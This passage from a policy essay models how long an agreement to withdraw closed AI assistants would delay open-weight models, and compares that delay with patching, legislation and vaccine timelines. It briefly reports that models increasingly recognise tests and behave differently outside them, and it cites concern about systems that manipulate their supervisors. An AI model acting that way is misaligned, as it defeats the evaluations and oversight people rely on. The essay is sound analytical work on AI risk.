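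| Leading closed assistants withdrawn | 20 million at $3 per million = $60 | 30 million at $0.50 per million = $15 |

While ChatGPT is on sale, few people pay for an unknown closed assistant, so a start-up does slightly better by publishing its model's weights. If the leading assistants were withdrawn, many more people would pay for a closed one, and hosting companies couldn't undercut its price because they wouldn't have the weights.

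Hosts already handle a great deal of open-model use. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI sold to developers at the end of March. Under a permissive licence, a host doesn't have to pay the model's developer. The host also receives customers' conversations and corrections, which Taboga counts among the most valuable things an AI company owns. The developer would lose more revenue and data if hundreds of millions of people came looking for a new assistant.

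Investors would also expect Moonshot to charge for its best assistant if it could, because they would be paying about 100 times its revenue. Taboga cites reports from July that the company was seeking a stock market listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, when its annual revenue was about $300 million.

A developer could charge more for a closed model only while nobody published the weights of a comparable one. If Moonshot kept its next assistant closed and Amazon released the weights of one almost as good, customers would pay Moonshot only for the difference in quality. One company determined to keep publishing would therefore be enough to keep open models improving. A company that sells processors or cloud services seems most likely to do this, since it doesn't need to profit from the model.

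But such companies don't always publish their best work. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, long offered its biggest models only through its own service. According to Interconnects, Alibaba announced within days of K3's launch that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Ding and Anderson reported that by the autumn it had introduced a flagship without publishing the weights. Competition from another open developer seems to have pushed Alibaba towards publishing, but the effect didn't last.

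OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest models and publish the weights of smaller ones, GPT-OSS and Gemma, which run on modest hardware. Meta's Llama was the leading open model family for years, but Lambert's July ranking doesn't mark the company's best model, Muse Spark 1.1, as open-weight. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and it could easily make that interval longer.

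After an agreement, more open developers would probably sell their best assistant and publish only an older or smaller version. Open models would keep improving but would fall further behind the best assistant on sale, which would come from a company outside the agreement. People who could pay for that assistant would notice little difference. Those who need the weights, such as hospitals and researchers, would wait longer for each improvement.

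The rush of new customers could also slow the next generation of models. Lambert points out that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve than American ones, so more of their processors could go to training. If tens of millions of former ChatGPT users arrived, Moonshot would have to choose between using its processors to serve them and using them to train its next model, and US export controls would limit how quickly it could buy more.

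## How large a lag is large enough

If Moonshot had to use its processors to serve former ChatGPT users, its next model would come later, and a restriction agreement would give the signatories more time than today's lag suggests. How much more depends on how fast open developers would keep improving their models, and whether the total is enough depends on what the signatories want the time for.

### The delay an agreement buys

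Suppose the closed developers withdraw their assistants today, when the best open model is L months behind. Had they carried on, their assistants would have reached some higher level after τ months. Open developers need L months' worth of progress to match the withdrawn assistants and another τ months' worth to reach the higher level. If they move at a fraction s of the old frontier pace, they get there after (τ + L)/s months. The public would otherwise have had that level after τ months, so the agreement delays it by

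(τ + L)/s − τ.

If open models lag closed ones by 4 months, open developers need 16 months' worth of progress to reach the level closed assistants would have reached in a year. At half the old pace, that takes 32 months, which is 20 months later than closed assistants would have got there. The table gives the delay for the same level under other assumptions. The 4-month lag is Epoch AI's average for general capability, 7 months is the top of its range for hacking, and 10 months is the longest recent estimate from private benchmarks.

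| Pace of open developers (s) | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same pace as the old frontier) | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 2/3 | 12 months | 16.5 months | 21 months |
| 1/2 | 20 months | 26 months | 32 months |

The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured s, but they show that s matters more than L. At full pace, raising the lag from 4 months to 10 adds 6 months of delay, while halving the pace adds between 16 and 22 months. The delay can be written as L/s + τ(1/s − 1), and the second term grows with τ when s is below 1. At half pace, each further year of progress therefore adds another year to the delay, while at full pace the delay stays at L.

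The formula probably overstates the early delay, because open developers have already saved millions of answers from closed assistants and might catch up at full pace before slowing down. The delay would then be L + τ(1/s − 1), which at half pace is 16, 19 and 22 months for the three lags. In that case the lag matters more than the pace at first. For a level only three months ahead, halving the pace adds three months, while a lag of 10 months instead of 4 adds six.

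Open developers might also speed up, since they would gain customers and revenue. Mozilla's doubling times for task length imply that s is already about 1.4, though few other measurements support this. At that pace, open models would overtake the old trend for closed models within a year, after which an agreement would no longer delay anything.

Recent events offer only hints about s. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Chinese developers pressed ahead with models tuned for hacking while some American companies slowed their releases over security risks. This evidence covers only a few weeks, when strong American assistants were still on sale and anyone could copy them. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases after losing access to advanced processors.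 The article estimates that the lag of Chinese models could grow from 3–6 months to about nine months if better defences against distillation also hold them back. An agreement would add to those pressures, so its own effect would be hard to isolate.

The value of L also depends on the day the companies sign. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag by subtracting release dates, using a version of the Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had appeared in between. If open developers released a model every six months, each two months behind on its first day, the lag would climb from two months to eight and then drop back, with an average of five. Companies that signed just before a release would see most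 of the lag disappear within weeks.

### Delay as the whole benefit

No minimum lag applies to an agreement meant to slow public access, because the delay is its entire benefit. Supporters have to decide whether a given number of months outweighs the agreement's drawbacks.

On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5.4 scores about 6 points higher than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released just under four months earlier, in November 2025. A four-month delay would hold the public back by roughly that much, which many people would not notice in ordinary use. A 20-month delay is longer than the 17 months between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, whose scores differ by 29 points, and anyone who used both would notice the difference.

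*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital's IT department usually can't. In the paper's model, which gives each group a constant chance per month of finding a substitute, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

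Ordinary users who want a model on their own machine would wait longest, since small models lag further behind. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Mozilla itself describes such a model as open but says most people who have it can't run it. If hosting companies were slow to meet the demand, the agreement would delay casual users by many months and organised attackers by very few. That suits people who worry about dependence on chatbots, but people who worry about attacks would want attackers delayed longer than casual users.

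### Gaining time for a response

An agreement meant to gain time has to delay a capability for longer than the response takes. Responses vary from weeks to decades.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's safety evaluation of GLM-5.3 took two weeks, and every lag in the table is long enough for that. But a two-week test can find known dangers more easily than it can rule out new ones, and Anthropic's question about biological weapons was still open after nine months. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing is getting harder because models now more often recognise a test and behave differently outside it.

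Laws are slower. When the US government used existing powers to control exports of model weights, it gave companies four months to comply. New legislation takes longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 51 months later. Legislators could amend an existing law faster, but a country that starts from nothing should expect the process to take years.

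Software repairs fall between these, and AI has begun to change them. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* describes a single pass over the code in which Mozilla found and patched 271 bugs before release. A restriction agreement would allow coding systems, so signatories could keep supplying this kind of help.

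A fix protects nobody until users install it, and AI has sped up that step much less. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after it ships the fix because some people update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Fifty-nine days after Microsoft published a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through computers that still lacked it and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The flaw in Log4j, a component used in a vast amount of other software, became public in December 2021, and a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade. The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and repair flaws across the industry in the time left, and that deploying the repairs is the hard part.

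Installing updates late has also become more dangerous, because a capable model can study a fix and work out the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows. The model built eight working attacks from each set, and all eight Windows attacks gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar result with the downloadable GLM-5.3, so defenders have already lost their lead in this skill. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware crews, which change tactics in a week.

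Biological defences take longer still. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine just under 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, even with enormous funding and relevant research already done. Vaccinating most people took much longer.

Setting the delay equal to a response time of R months gives the fastest pace at which open developers could run without beating the response:

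s = (τ + L)/(τ + R).

The next table applies this to a capability that closed assistants would have reached in a year. Each cell shows pace as a percentage of the old frontier pace.

| Response | Time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period under existing export powers | 4 months | 100% | 119% | 138% |
| First Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | 70% | 83% | 96% |
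| The longer of Amodei's estimates of useful extra time for alignment research | 24 months | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties on model developers | 51 months | 25% | 30% | 35% |

An order under existing powers would almost always arrive in time. For a vaccine to arrive in time, open developers would have to lose somewhere between a small part and about a third of their speed. A new law on the European timetable would arrive in time only if they lost at least two-thirds of their speed, and slowing them that much would take far more than a pact among their competitors.

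The table assumes that work on the response begins only when closed assistants would have reached the capability. A government that started on the day of signing would have at least 16 months, even if open developers kept up their full pace. But it would have had 12 of those months without any agreement, so most of the time comes from starting early.

Both sides of the race are also uncertain, and this raises the lag that defenders need. Commey derives the chance that a selected group of defenders deploys its protection before attackers find a substitute. If deployment takes a months on average and a substitute takes b months on average, and nobody else releases the model in the meantime, the chance is

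b / (a + b).

With an average response of a = 6 and an average delay of b = 7, the defenders win only 54% of the time, even though the delay is longer than the response. To win 80% of the time, they need an average delay four times as long as their average response. In Commey's worst case, deployment takes two years on average and a substitute takes three months, and a full year of exclusive access gives the defenders an 11% chance of winning.

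That formula is pessimistic for defenders because it treats attackers as equally likely to find a substitute in the first month as in any later one. Open-weight releases are more regular than that, so defenders could often count on at least a few weeks before a substitute appears. Commey's parameter values are also illustrative. Across 2,048 combinations of them, keeping the model under control was the best policy in 18% of cases and releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44%. These shares changed a great deal when he widened or narrowed the ranges, so his model's warning about averages is more useful than its rankings.

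### Keeping human models out of the strongest systems

The key date for an agreement meant to keep models of humans out of the strongest systems is when open models, which learn from human text, become dangerous themselves.

Suppose a system with a detailed model of people becomes dangerous at a level K months beyond today's closed assistants. Closed developers would reach that level after K months without an agreement, while open developers would reach it after (K + L)/s months with one, where L is their lag in months and s is their pace as a fraction of full pace. If K is 24 and L is 7, open developers arrive after 31 months at full pace, about 46 at two-thirds and 62 at half. Meanwhile, the signatories' systems would stay ahead of open ones, and the gap would grow if s were below 1.

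Staying ahead is not enough, though. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about systems that are hard to check and good at manipulating their supervisors, and a system can be both without being the most capable in the world. Even if the strongest systems contained no human models, a slightly weaker open model could cause the harm Kumar and Garrabrant describe. The agreement would then have changed who built the dangerous system first, but it would have achieved more if the signatories had used the extra months to develop a technical system that could help defend against it, or to learn how to inspect systems that model people.

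Nobody knows K. If it is small, a lag of a few months makes up most of the time available. If it is many years, the present lag hardly affects the date, which depends almost entirely on s. K might also be negative, since the dangerous level could lie below the best assistants already on sale. Open models would then reach that level within the current lag, or may have reached it already, and the agreement could at most keep the signatories from making the same mistake.

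### Ending mass use

No future lag is long enough to end mass use if people are content with the models they can already get. The agreement slows the arrival of better assistants but does not make existing open-weight models less capable or less available.

Benchmark scores suggest that open-weight models are already good enough for most of what people ask. In July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, scores 141, and Commey notes that it runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model published in April 2026, scores 152, slightly above GPT-5.

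The comparison is imperfect because Epoch's index measures hard reasoning, while GPT-4o's users liked the model partly for its manner, voice mode and pictures. A higher score doesn't mean a model is more pleasant to talk to. But most ChatGPT requests don't require much reasoning.

Mozilla's September report makes a stronger claim, that "either model does the job" on tasks that take a skilled person under eight hours. That is too generous, because an open model with a seven-hour limit on METR's measure fails about half of seven-hour tasks. But it should do much better on short tasks, and most everyday requests would take a person only minutes. Mozilla's chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

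The same report surveyed about 1,400 developers on what makes open models difficult to use. Twenty-seven percent named the cost of computing, 24% named maintenance, and 17% said performance was not good enough. Developers who have stayed with open models are probably easier to please than the public, and the question was about current models, but the results still suggest that quality is no longer the main obstacle.

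The best evidence on the other side concerns paid work. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek R1, an open model released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its money from. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but if they are roughly right, open models became good enough for professional use only in the summer of 2026. An agreement signed in early 2025 might therefore have kept many workers from having a useful substitute, but one signed now would come after Z.ai and Moonshot had released GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

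Some everyday tasks are also too hard for older models. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test nearly tripled in the ten months to September 2026, so most people relying on a model from late 2025 would get stuck assembling a bookcase. An agreement could delay such help, along with assistants that manage a household's paperwork for days without supervision. It would therefore limit the growth of mass use more than it would reduce current use. That would do little for someone who objects to people confiding in machines, because confiding needs no new capability.

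No study has directly tested how large a lag is large enough. A good one would replace people's usual assistant with a year-old open model for several weeks, without telling them which model they had, and record which tasks they gave up on. Until someone runs such a study, the best guide is how popular GPT-4o was when it was current.

### Lags that differ by ability

The lag L varies widely between skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for hacking than Epoch finds for general capability. In biology the lag may be close to zero. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model on troubleshooting and the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and DeepSeek's and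 Moonshot's open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score. A lag of four months in general capability can therefore coincide with almost no lag in one dangerous skill. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so the test doesn't show that a novice with gpt-oss could make a pathogen.

Which lag matters depends on how the abilities combine to cause harm. An attack that needs biological knowledge, long-range planning and persuasive writing becomes possible only when open models have all three, so the longest lag determines the delay. If any one of several abilities is enough to cause a harm, the shortest lag determines it. For example, if the lags are 0, 4 and 7 months and open developers keep their full pace, the first kind of harm is delayed by 7 months and the second is not delayed at all.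 Governments that planned around the average lag would underestimate the first delay and overestimate the second.

A lower price also shortens the practical lag where a model fails only some of the time, because an attacker can make more attempts for the same money. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a full run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 70 attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts can't make up for a skill that a model lacks altogether.

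### Ageing weights

A defender of the agreement might reply that published models become outdated. A model trained in 2026 won't contain the tax rules of 2029, and users may compare it with newer systems they have read about. Flaws also persist because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a correction to an open model works only where the people building on it choose to install it.

Some problems with old models are easy to fix. A host can connect an old model to a search engine and give it the current tax rules with each question, and anyone with the weights can train it on newer text. An old model also stays the same for people who rely on it, which AISI counts as a benefit. GPT-4o users lost that stability when OpenAI retired the model.

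The ageing of existing models would help end mass use only if new open releases stopped or nearly stopped. As long as even one company keeps releasing them, users can switch to a newer model every year or so. With s at zero, existing assistants would slowly get worse at questions about the present but stay as good as ever at comforting someone or correcting their grammar. How quickly people would then stop using them is unknown, because open developers have never stopped releasing models for long enough to show it.

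### Surprise releases

Forecasts of the lag have a poor record even over a few months. In *Prediction*, written in June, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the main Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on December 3. He did not believe this forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, the best open model was still 93 days behind in Raschka's comparison, which used a different version of the index.

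The lag could also shrink or disappear. Taboga sees no tendency for closed models to pull away, and thinks one cannot rule out an open release that overtakes them and costs much less. A thief could also close the gap by publishing a signatory's weights, and so could a signatory that left the agreement and released everything it had built.

A simple calculation shows how much this risk matters. Suppose that in each month of the delay there is a chance h that some release erases what remains of it. If the planned delay is D months, the expected delay is

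[1 − (1 − h)^D] / h.

If a delay has a 5% risk of ending early each month, a figure invented for illustration, a planned delay of 4 months lasts 3.7 months on average. A planned delay of 20 months lasts 12.8, and one of 32 months lasts 16.1. The 32-month delay, the longest in the first table, loses half its length because it leaves the most time for something to go wrong. Signatories who needed 32 months to respond would have to begin early enough to finish 16 months into the delay.
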